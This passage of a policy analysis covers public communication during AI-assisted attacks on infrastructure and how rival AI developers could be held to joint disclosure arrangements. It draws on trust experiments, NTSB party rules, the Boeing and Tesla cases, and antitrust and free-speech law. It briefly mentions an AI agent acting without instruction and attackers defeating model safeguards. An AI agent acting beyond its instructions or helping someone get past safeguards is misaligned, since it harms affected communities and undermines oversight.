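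**It made a material difference.** This claim needs a comparison. Suppose evaluators send the attacker's prompts to the model 100 times and get working code in 30 runs, while a model that anyone can download produces it in 25. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the evaluators could not conclude that the company's model helped the attacker more than the downloadable one would have. They would also not know whether he could have succeeded without AI. The centre should therefore say what the comparison was, for example a search engine, an older model or a skilled accomplice. The experts who thought that AI had saved the August water attackers time and skill were making a limited claim of this kind. For a pathogen, evaluators could not safely repeat the attack and would have to use harmless substitutes, so their answer would be slower and less certain.

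**It acted without instruction.** This claim is separate from the claim about material difference, because an agent can act without instruction and achieve nothing. It can also be quicker to prove, as it was in the Hugging Face case. Explaining why an agent acted takes longer, and Anthropic had to revise its first diagnosis. A developer's first statement could be, "Our agent did this. We have found no instruction to do it, and we are still looking."

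Officials can release each claim as soon as they have the evidence for it, and should name whoever supplied the evidence.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often fear that admitting what they don't know will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure about unemployment, India's tigers or global temperatures. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 4.52 without a caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

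The effect is easier to judge as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. A gap of 0.55 means that if we picked one person who saw no caveat and one who read the vague sentence, the first would trust the number more about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentence had no effect. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range (0.03) and fell slightly with the vague sentence (0.21).

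The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw different versions of a real article about unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the extra uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less. The word "estimated" on its own didn't lower trust either, but in the online tests people didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

A centre should therefore write "between six and nine utilities" instead of "several utilities, though this may change". Statements about an AI's role often contain no number, but a centre could print a probability range beside a word such as "likely", which American intelligence agencies define as 55 to 80%. People reading about unemployment are calmer than people who have lost their water supply, so the results may not carry over fully.

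Hiding uncertainty can lead to a greater loss of trust later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. Half were told that it was 60% effective. The other half were told that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the speaker equally. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had been given the single figure (d = 0.34), and so did their intention to get vaccinated.

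The 40% figure was also outside the cautious speaker's range, so that speaker was wrong too but still lost less trust. The cautious version differed in several ways, including an explanation and softer wording, so it is unclear which difference helped. The scenario is still close to what happens with an AI's role, because early findings can change, as they did in Monterrey.

### Companies that disclose first

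Crisis researchers use the phrase "stealing thunder" for announcing your own bad news before someone else does. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. In the main experiment, 201 students read about a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. On a scale of 1 to 9, they rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 when a committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. The rating rose to 5.63 if he also explained why he was coming forward, and to 5.73 if he explained how his team had found the problem, though neither explanation added any facts about the donation itself.

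This suits a developer in the first days of an incident, when it knows how it found the problem but not everything that went wrong. The gains were smaller when the researchers pooled all six experiments, and the explanations did not make the wrongdoer seem more competent. The students were judging a politician or a doctor, and may be harder on a company with lawyers. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports that disclosing first worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Zhou and Shin examined six pairs of real cases in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* and concluded that disclosing first may not work as well in every culture.

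A company that discloses a crisis itself benefits, but the public may not. *Is old news no news?* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere, 2016) found that people paid less attention to later bad publicity about a crisis when the organisation had disclosed it itself. OpenAI reported the June alert five weeks after its first statement, when by this logic fewer people would have been paying attention. A centre should encourage companies to disclose early, and should give later corrections as much prominence as the first announcement.

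Nobody seems to have run experiments like these on announcements about AI incidents. The nearest work may be a 2023 paper by Longoni, Cian and Kyung on mistakes in public services. They found that hearing about one AI system's failure lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than hearing about one official's failure lowered their opinion of other officials. If that holds in an emergency, a vague statement that "an AI" was involved would hurt every developer. Naming the model would be fairer once there is good enough evidence to identify it.

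### One voice or several

Emergency managers commonly advise officials to speak with one voice, and some of the best evidence for this comes from experiments on contradictory messages. In *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information*, Nagler, Vogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether contradictory health news makes people less receptive to other, undisputed health advice. They planned to show American adults news stories and social media posts at two points over 28 days, according to MedPath. People who had seen conflicting stories were then more resistant to advertisements for widely recommended habits. The University of Minnesota reports that much of the effect came from a general backlash against health advice and research. A public dispute over an AI's role could therefore make people less willing to follow the advice about water.

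*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) looked at 48 experiments and found that showing disagreement among experts never had a positive effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting a gap in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (d = −0.12).

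But everyone can agree on something false. *Crisis communication strategies for health officials* recounts how, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the director of the CDC, the surgeon general and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, all wrongly dismissed the value of face masks. Their agreement made the error more convincing. A centre that cleared every statement could likewise make a developer's mistaken assurance that it had shut an attacker out more convincing.

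Enforcing agreement can also breed distrust. In interviews for *Navigating distrust and competing priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Florida state legislator complained that legislators could not question the state's top public health official during the pandemic. Other participants thought that inconsistent messages had undermined trust, and both complaints may be right.

The evidence against contradictory public messages comes from randomised experiments, while the evidence against silencing people comes mostly from episodes and interviews. This makes the case against contradiction look stronger than it is, because the experiments measure trust and receptiveness and cannot show how much harm results when the agreed message is wrong. In the mask case, a dissenting scientist would have done more good than a consistent message.

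The public's response also depends on who speaks. *Health authorities' health risk communication with the public during pandemics*, a review, cites five studies in which people trusted messages about pandemic risk most when they came from health professionals. In a Japanese trial, health professionals persuaded people to stay at home more effectively than the governor did. *Dangerous liaisons* (Farjam, Bianchi and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 1,131 adults in Lombardy, people responded more to appeals to protect others when scientists recommended the measures. A single spokesperson would have the advantage of expertise on only one subject.

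The most sensible compromise is for the government and the developer to speak separately, but share drafts, publish at the same time and state any disagreement openly. For example, a statement might read: "The FBI believes the attacker used the company's model to write most of the code. The company thinks the share was smaller. Both agree that the company has closed the attacker's accounts. An outside laboratory will report on 3 May." *Public perceptions of conflicting information surrounding COVID-19*, based on a national survey, likewise advises officials to acknowledge uncertainty and changes in advice explicitly.

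Given the results on expert disagreement, the centre shouldn't expect public approval for disclosing a dispute. But the dispute will probably come out anyway, and the minority may be right. Nobody at Brentwood would have been worse off for hearing in the first week that some scientists doubted a sealed envelope would contain the anthrax. Speakers can disagree about the AI's role for weeks without endangering anyone, but a dispute about what residents should do must be heard within the hour. In the meantime, the centre should give the more cautious advice if it places little burden on residents, and the dissenter should remain free to publish.

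### What to withhold, and for how long

A centre should withhold whatever would help someone repeat the attack. In a cyberattack, that includes prompts that still defeat a model's safeguards, code for a flaw that the manufacturer has not fixed, and lists of other sites with the same equipment. In a biological attack, it includes how the attacker obtained and prepared the pathogen. Saying that a company's safeguards failed gives an attacker very little help, and embarrassment is not a reason to withhold it. The name of the model is a harder case, because copycats could try the model before the weakness is fixed. Delaying the name by a few days is reasonable if the developer is using the time to fix the weakness.

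The Traffic Light Protocol, the set of colour labels used in CISA's playbook, helps to sort the remaining information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains the protocol, and whoever supplies a piece of information chooses its label.

| Label | Who may see it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people in the conversation | Prompts that still work |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation, as needed | Details of a suspect's accounts |
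| AMBER | The same, plus clients who need it | Which utilities the attacker scanned |
| GREEN | The wider professional community | Signs of intrusion that operators can look for |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The public statement |

The labels have two weaknesses for this purpose. A developer could mark all its transcripts RED, and the labels have no expiry date. The centre can address the first by asking for a sentence marked CLEAR, such as "The company's records show that the attacker asked about nine utilities", with every restricted item.

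Each restriction on what the public is told should carry a reason and a review date, such as "RED, because this prompt still defeats two models' safeguards; CISA to review on 20 March". The reviewer should not be the supplier, and if the reason no longer applies, the centre should publish the information. Software researchers already use deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix one and publishes the details if it misses the deadline. Automatic publication would be reckless for a method of making a pathogen, which may never become safe to release. A review would still be useful, because it could show whether a company was using the label to hide information that would embarrass it but not harm the public.

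### A model holding statement

Suppose intruders appear to have entered the control system of a regional water utility, and investigators have found code that may be AI-generated.

> If you live in Alder, Birch or Coley, boil tap water for one minute before you drink it, cook with it or brush your teeth, and keep doing so until we tell you to stop. The water pressure fell at 05:40 this morning after an unauthorised change to the pump settings, and low pressure can let germs into the pipes. Engineers restored the pressure at 07:15. We do not yet know whether any germs got in, and we expect the first test results at noon tomorrow. Some code on the pump controllers may have come from an AI model, but we have not confirmed this. We do not know which model it might be or whether it made any difference. The FBI is examining the code, and we have asked several AI companies to check their records.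 We are not publishing the code, because other towns use the same equipment. We will review that decision on Friday. Our next update is at 14:00 today, on this page and on 740 AM radio, even if we have nothing new.

The first paragraph works on its own and is short enough for an American phone alert. Engineers and the health department can approve it without consulting the FBI or any AI company.

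"An unauthorised change" is deliberately neutral, because it would still be accurate if the culprit turned out to be a foreign state, a former employee or an AI agent acting without instructions. "Hackers attacked our water" would rule out the former employee and the AI agent before anyone had checked.

The paragraph about AI states a possibility, then what remains unknown, then who is looking into it. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, the vague phrase "there is some uncertainty" reduced trust, so the paragraph avoids it. It doesn't name the companies, since a request to check records doesn't prove involvement. The word "several" must be accurate when the centre publishes the statement. An early guess can stick, as the one about a stream in North Carolina did in 2001, so officials should include this paragraph only if the suspicion is already circulating or reporters are likely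 to learn of it within hours. Otherwise they can delete it and the statement still makes sense.

By 14:00 the centre may have heard from two companies. If one has found nothing, the update could read, "One company has searched its records from the past 30 days and found no matching account. We are waiting for the others." If a company reports a match and the FBI agrees that the records fit the code, the centre can confirm that the company's model was used. The centre will have to wait for the evaluators to determine whether the model made a difference, and it should give a date for their first report.

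## What can bind competing developers to one arrangement?

Rival developers could promise to share drafts and publish at the same time, but each would be tempted to break the promise in the first hours of an attack. Customers, reporters and regulators would be looking for someone to blame, and the first company to give a clear account would influence all of them. For example, OpenAI's statement that the Mexican attacker had used "non-OpenAI models" pointed reporters towards Anthropic. A joint arrangement will hold only if a company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by speaking first.

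### Why a rival would break ranks

Suppose an attacker used models from two developers, Alpha and Beta, to damage several water systems. Both companies have promised to say nothing about each other's role until a joint statement that evening. Each can wait or tell reporters at noon about the other's role. The table shows each company's hypothetical losses from departing customers and lawsuits, in millions of dollars, with Alpha's first.

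| | Beta waits | Beta speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha waits** | 20, 20 | 60, 5 |
| **Alpha speaks first** | 5, 60 | 35, 35 |

If Beta waits, Alpha loses 20 by waiting and 5 by speaking, so speaking reduces its loss by 15. If Beta speaks, Alpha loses 60 by waiting and 35 by speaking, so speaking reduces its loss by 25. Alpha does better by speaking whatever Beta does, and the same is true of Beta. Both therefore speak and lose 35 each, although each would have lost only 20 if both had kept their promise to wait. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

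A penalty for speaking early changes nothing if it is below 15, and if it is above 25 it makes waiting the better choice whatever the other company does. In between, the choice depends on what each company expects of the other. With a penalty of 20, if Alpha expects Beta to wait, it loses 20 by waiting and 25 by speaking, so it waits. If Alpha thinks Beta is already talking to reporters, it loses 60 by waiting and 55 by speaking, so it speaks. A false rumour that one company has spoken could therefore break the arrangement even though both wanted to keep it.

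Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes a similar collapse in experiments on climate cooperation. When players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, they stopped contributing, even if they preferred the cooperative outcome and understood the stakes. Mengesha attributes this to uncertainty about how others would respond, and proposes that developers, cloud companies and agencies file "if-then" plans with a public registry before a crisis. Seeing Beta's plan would make Alpha more confident that Beta will wait, which helps most when the penalty is in the middle range.

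The penalty also has to be larger if a company might escape it. Companies can often dispute whether a remark to a reporter counts as "speaking first". If a guaranteed penalty would have to exceed 25, the penalty must exceed 50 when an arbiter would punish only half of all breaches, and 100 when it would punish only a quarter.

The joint centre can threaten to withhold evidence instead of imposing a fine. If it is due to give Alpha evidence worth 30 million to Alpha's legal defence, that threat is enough to hold Alpha to the arrangement. Once Alpha has received most of the evidence, the rest is worth perhaps 5 million, and the threat no longer works.

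The prospect of future incidents also helps hold companies to the arrangement. Suppose one broken promise would end cooperation permanently. Alpha would save 15 now but lose an extra 15 in every later incident that involved both companies, so it gains by breaking its promise unless it expects at least one such incident. If each incident has a probability *p* of being followed by another, the expected number of later ones is *p*/(1 − *p*), which reaches one when *p* is 50%. A company that fears it won't survive the week may not consider later incidents.

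The calculation leaves out the public, who may be better off if Alpha breaks from the arrangement when Beta is hiding a serious failure. A penalty should therefore apply to claims about a rival or about the centre's unfinished findings, but not to a company admitting its own failure or telling customers to switch off a dangerous product.

### Five instruments, from weakest to strongest

| Instrument | What a company risks by breaking it | Main weakness |
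|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Bad press | Nobody can enforce it |
| Membership contract | Damages or expulsion | The company can leave, and courts are slow |
| Condition of access | Evidence and advance notice that it wants | The threat fades once it has them |
| Procurement or licence condition | Government contracts or permission to operate | Free speech law restricts the terms |
| Statute | Fines and court orders | Legislatures are slow and can rarely require silence |

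**Public pledges.** In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and other industry leaders agreed that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to acting on that agreement. Competition and profit would also hinder a pledge to publish jointly. The White House Accord is weak too, because it is only "morally binding" and nobody can sue a company for breaking it. Mengesha uses the economists' term "cheap talk" for promises that are easy to make and that companies are unlikely to keep. Reporters can still quote a pledge against a company that breaks it, but more bad press may matter little to a company already in a scandal.

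**Membership contracts.** The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is the closest existing contract among the leading developers. It lets its six members share three kinds of information about risks from their models, but none of the nine permitted uses of that information covers public statements. The closest permitted use, preparing for incidents, covers only procedures and countermeasures that a company works out in advance. The agreement therefore discourages a member from publicly accusing a rival based on what that rival told it, but it doesn't cover information the member gets from its own logs, a victim or the police.

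The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, though it gives no figures and is judging its own project. It mentions no penalty for misusing information, and says the agreement is deliberately narrow so that companies share what the technical teams need. Adding press statements to the agreement could make engineers more careful about what they share, so a separate contract would be safer.

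That contract could include a fixed payment for breach. American courts generally enforce such a payment if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is meant as a punishment. In the invented example, Alpha's early statement saves Alpha 15 and costs Beta 40 if Beta is waiting. If Beta has already spoken, Alpha's reply saves Alpha 25 and costs Beta 30. In either case, compensating Beta would cost Alpha more than it had gained, so a payment based on an honest estimate would be large enough to deter a breach.

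In a real case, Beta would struggle to separate the customers it lost because of Alpha's statement from those it lost because of the attack, and a judgment could take years. Mengesha suggests bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act on their declared plans. Bonds would avoid some of that delay, and a neutral body could hold the money from the start. That body would still need to decide quickly what counts as a breach, and companies would accept its decisions only if they trusted it to treat their rivals the same way.

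According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry go further and set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The best-known American example is FINRA, which can fine and expel stockbrokers. FINRA's power comes from a federal law that requires most brokerage firms to join before they trade with the public. Without a similar law, a developer that disliked a fine could leave the AI body and keep operating.

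### The aviation model: access in return for restraint

The fullest example of a condition of access is in American accident investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and serious road, rail, pipeline and marine accidents. Few of its engineers know a particular aircraft as well as the manufacturer does, so it invites the manufacturer, the airline and others to join the investigation as "parties". Only the Federal Aviation Administration and, in marine cases, the Coast Guard have a legal right to take part.

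Each company representative signs a party agreement, the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. The attached guidance describes participation as "a privilege" that "confers no rights or benefits". The company may not withhold anything relevant from the NTSB, and it may not send lawyers, insurers or executives without technical expertise. It must name a coordinator who can answer requests with little need for higher approval. An AI developer's liaison in a joint centre would need the same authority, since one who had to call head office about every question would be of little use in the first hour.

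In return, the company's engineers work in the groups that examine the evidence. They sign each group's field notes and can write specific objections next to passages they dispute. They can also comment on the group's draft factual report, but the group's NTSB chairman makes the final decision. The company may propose findings and a probable cause, and the NTSB then does its own analysis without the company. The company also learns early about any fault it may need to fix in other aircraft.

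Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a party to an NTSB investigation may not release information it obtained during the investigation until the NTSB has done so, with few exceptions. At the scene, the official spokesperson is a member of the Board, and a party may not comment even on facts that the Board member has just announced. Company staff may pass information to colleagues who need it to deal with a safety problem, but messages to customers or other outsiders need approval from the NTSB's investigator-in-charge. The text was still in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw (2025).

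The party agreement also bars parties from giving opinions or analysis outside the investigation until the Board adopts its final report, which often takes a year or more. Until then, the NTSB's own staff may disclose only verified facts. The agreement does allow urgent warnings. If airlines need to check a part, for example, the manufacturer can write to them after the investigator-in-charge has seen and approved a draft.

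The NTSB has little power to punish a company that breaks these rules. In the 2022 regulations its largest civil fine was $1,850, and that applied to other offences. In the payoff example a company gains at least 15 million by speaking early, so a fine of that size would not deter it. The NTSB relies instead on the value of a place in the investigation, and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with an agency they will deal with again.

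### What Boeing lost and what it kept

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 over Portland, Oregon. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later. On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, the Boeing executive in charge of quality for its airliners, briefed reporters. According to press accounts, she said that workers at the factory had opened the plug without filing the required paperwork, so nobody later knew that its bolts needed to be put back.

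Two days later, the NTSB (2024) complained in a letter to Boeing's chief executive that Lund had released non-public information and speculated about the cause without its knowledge or consent. Some of what she said was wrong or new to the investigators, and the agency treated the new part as evidence that Boeing had withheld information. In the same letter, its second warning that year, the agency objected to a remark by Boeing's chief engineer on 18 June that another incident, the side-to-side rolling of a Southwest Airlines jet, had nothing to do with design or manufacturing. The NTSB had not ruled out either cause.

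The NTSB considered removing Boeing from the investigation but chose a narrower sanction. Boeing lost access to the information that investigators were producing and the right to question other participants at a hearing in August. The NTSB also planned to subpoena Boeing's witnesses. Boeing remained a party to the investigation, so it still had a duty to protect information from public release.

The NTSB also reported the disclosure to the Justice Department. This may have worried Boeing more than losing access. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) notes that prosecutors were already investigating Boeing in relation to an agreement that had let it avoid trial after two earlier 737 Max crashes. Boeing apologised publicly the same day.

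The NTSB particularly objected that Boeing had presented the inquiry as a search for the person who had worked on the plug. In June 2025 it found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Lund's description of the missing paperwork was broadly right, but it drew attention to individual workers and away from their managers. An AI developer could shift attention in the same way by describing how cleverly an attacker got round its safeguards before anyone had assessed them.

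### Why Tesla's case is less encouraging

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed in Mountain View, California, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla was a party to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation but published data from the car. When the board objected, chief executive Elon Musk replied that Tesla released "critical crash data affecting public safety immediately" and that doing otherwise would be unsafe, according to a timeline by Fortune (2018).

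The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, phoned Musk on 6 April to explain the rules, and Musk told him that Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April Tesla issued another statement, which the NTSB (2018) called incomplete and speculative. Sumwalt revoked Tesla's status the next day. Korosec (2018) reported that the company had withdrawn to avoid being removed, and that leaving made it free to share information that could influence the public.

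In the April statement, Tesla argued that the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention, and said nothing about Autopilot's part in it. In 2020 the NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone.

Musk's argument about safety matters because a rule that delayed a warning to other drivers would be dangerous. But the party agreement already provided a way to send urgent safety messages, and the data Tesla released gave other owners little to act on. They were mainly about whether Huang had held the wheel and seen earlier warnings. A joint centre could test any early statement by asking whether it tells people something they need to do.

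The two cases also suggest that ending a company's benefits while keeping its restrictions is a better sanction than expulsion. Removing Tesla ended both, although Tesla still had some reason to behave because it remained a party to two other investigations. Boeing lost the benefits but remained bound by the restrictions. A joint centre should write into its agreement that the limits on speaking continue for a fixed time after a company loses its access.

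### How much of this would work for AI

The NTSB can exclude a manufacturer and still get the evidence it needs, because it can subpoena records, enter property and take possession of wreckage. No American agency has comparable powers over AI incidents. Excluding a developer from a joint centre may therefore hurt the centre more than the developer, since the centre might lose its best source of information about the attack.

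The centre could still offer developers information they want. In an attack that involved several models, each company would want to know what its rivals and the victims had found. It would also want to see draft statements that mentioned it, and to learn from the police whether the attacker was still active. The centre should share this information gradually, because a company that received everything on the first day would lose little by leaving the arrangement afterwards.

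A ban on comment until a final report would also last far too long. An aircraft manufacturer's customers are airlines, which get private safety notices, but an AI developer may have millions of customers who need to know within days whether to change a password or stop using an agent. At most, a centre could reasonably ask for a restriction of about two or three days, covering only its findings and claims about other companies.

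### Procurement, licences and statutes

A company that breaks a condition in a government contract can face a larger loss. Mengesha suggests that developers with better crisis plans could get preference for government contracts or access to public computing power. This would influence only companies that want government business, and the threat of losing a contract would be weak if the agency depended on the company's model and had no replacement.

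Free speech law also limits the conditions the government can attach to its money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS had to declare their opposition to prostitution. The government may set terms for the work it pays for, but it may not use them to control what a recipient says outside that work. A Pentagon contract could probably require a developer to report incidents and to clear statements about Pentagon systems, but it probably could not require the developer to stay silent about an attack on a town's waterworks.

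A licence condition would apply to every company that wanted to operate. The nuclear rules show how much preparation this can produce, since a reactor cannot get an operating licence without an agreed emergency plan. No federal agency licenses frontier AI models, however, so Congress would first have to pass a law.

A statute is the strongest way to make companies disclose information, because legislators can set deadlines, require companies to keep logs and punish false statements, whether or not a company agrees. But a law that forbade a developer to discuss its own product during an emergency would probably fail in court under the First Amendment. The amendment doesn't restrict private contracts, so companies can more easily be bound to silence by agreements with one another.

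### Antitrust risk

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused. A joint statement that an attacker's accounts are closed carries little antitrust risk, because it concerns facts and affects neither prices nor products. The risk grows if the companies also agree to withdraw a product together, or never to criticise each other's safety records in advertising.

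Good intentions would not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. Developers who jointly delayed a product after an attack could expect the same ruling, unless some other law protected them.

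ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is plainly true of what a company does alone and probably true of most joint press work. But a company's lawyers may still advise it to stay out of a call with its rivals during an emergency, when nobody has time to study the antitrust question, so the companies should get an answer beforehand.

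In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement still seems to stand, though in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration among competitors. A group of companies can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The reply, called a business review letter, usually takes months, although in March 2020 the department promised answers within seven days for projects related to COVID-19. The letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

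The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange technical signs of an attack, and defensive measures against it, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. It also protects them from some lawsuits over what they share. Two developers could therefore compare an attacker's network addresses. The antitrust exemption does not mention joint public statements, and it would not cover an exchange about a suspect's questions on growing a pathogen unless a cyber threat was also involved.

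This law is also an unreliable basis for an arrangement. It lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups warned that another lapse would put at risk the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which finds and fixes software weaknesses.

The current extension of the US cyber information-sharing law ends on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck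 in Senate stalemate* (2026).

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers broader protection. Under section 708, companies can take part in a government-approved voluntary agreement and use it as a defence if somebody accuses them of violating antitrust law. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparedness. The Act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a large cyberattack or outbreak could qualify.
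2. The agency that wants the agreement obtains the Attorney General's approval to consult the companies. The Attorney General first consults the chair of the FTC.
3. The agency announces a meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and runs it with antitrust officials entitled to attend. The meeting is normally public, and the agency keeps a transcript.
4. The agency certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement with less effect on competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
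5. The agency publishes the final text, and companies choose whether to sign. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

A company that relies on the defence must show that it acted within the agreement. The defence fails if the company's purpose was to break antitrust law. The Act also offers a defence for some breaches of contract, which could help a developer that had promised a customer confidentiality but had to share evidence during an emergency.

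FEMA used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic so that competing manufacturers and distributors could coordinate supplies of masks, drugs and medical equipment. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. FEMA held a public meeting about the proposed agreement in May, and the agreement took effect on 17 August, about five months after the declaration. Companies then needed separate plans of action for particular products, and the plan for protective equipment came in December. If officials began to draft an AI agreement on the day of an attack, it would probably take effect after the emergency was over.

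The agreement concerned supplies, and nobody seems to have used section 708 mainly for public statements. The procedure would be excessive for a press release alone, but it makes more sense if developers also expect to act together, for example by suspending a capability in all their models while a utility repairs its controllers. Rules on public statements could then be one plan of action under a wider agreement.

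Section 708 is permanent, unlike most of the Act, so a voluntary agreement among developers would not depend on whether Congress extended the other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists Section 708 among the provisions without an expiry date. The Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for the other powers and describes a bill to extend them by five years. It is not clear whether Congress passed an extension in time, but the president was still invoking the Act to increase fuel production in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

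| Legal basis | What it protects | Status in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 policy statement | Well-designed sharing of cyber information, though it does not bind courts | Apparently still current |
| Information sharing law of 2015 | Exchange of technical signs of attack and defences | Expires on 11 December 2026 |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Any joint action within an approved agreement | Permanent, but no agreement covers AI incidents |

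### Free speech and official pressure

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) limits how far officials can pressure a company instead of using a contract. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun-rights advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, ruling that officials may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views they dislike. Officials may still argue and criticise. A White House aide could ask a developer to wait until the evening before commenting publicly, but could not add that its next contract might depend on the answer.

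In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held that they had no standing to seek an order against the officials because they had not shown that the government was likely to cause them future harm. It did not decide whether the pressure had been lawful, which left the boundary between persuasion and coercion somewhat unclear. A developer that officials had threatened directly would find it easier to show harm than a user whose post had disappeared.

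A company can agree to limit its own speech, and the safest limit covers only what the company receives through the joint centre. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court let a judge forbid a newspaper to publish information it had obtained through the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, partly because the paper could still publish the same information if it found it elsewhere. On that reasoning, a centre could ask Alpha not to reveal what Beta's logs contained, but it would have much more difficulty stopping Alpha from describing its own logs.

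### Investors and share sales

Listed companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon cannot always wait for a joint statement. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most of them to disclose a cyberattack on their own systems within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The Attorney General can postpone the disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. An attack on a water utility using Google's model would not trigger this rule, since Google's own systems would be intact, but a theft of the model might.

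Companies that plan to sell shares also face American legal restrictions on publicity that might stimulate demand for the shares before and during the sale. ABC News reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing towards public offerings, though OpenAI had put its own off until after 2026. In 2004, Google had to include an interview with its founders in its offering documents after *Playboy* published it shortly before the sale. The rules make allowances for ordinary factual information that a company regularly gives to its customers, and a warning to switch off a faulty product should be safe, but a statement praising the company's safeguards would be riskier.

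The offering documents must also be accurate. If a joint statement described a developer's role vaguely while its filing gave investors the details, reporters would notice within hours. A developer close to a sale therefore has reason to tell the centre everything early, and its lawyers have reason to argue over the statement's exact wording. An agreement should let companies make any disclosure that securities law requires, and ask them to warn the centre first where possible.

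### Employees who report problems

An agreement between companies and governments cannot stop employees from telling the authorities that a joint statement is false. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede reports of possible securities violations to the Commission, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. California's frontier AI law also protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues.

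These protections mostly cover reports to officials. An employee who gave a reporter the unpublished transcripts could still be fired or sued. If the officials who receive the report also belong to the centre that approved the false statement, an employee may reasonably prefer to go to a reporter. The agreement would be more credible if it named an authority outside the centre to receive such complaints.

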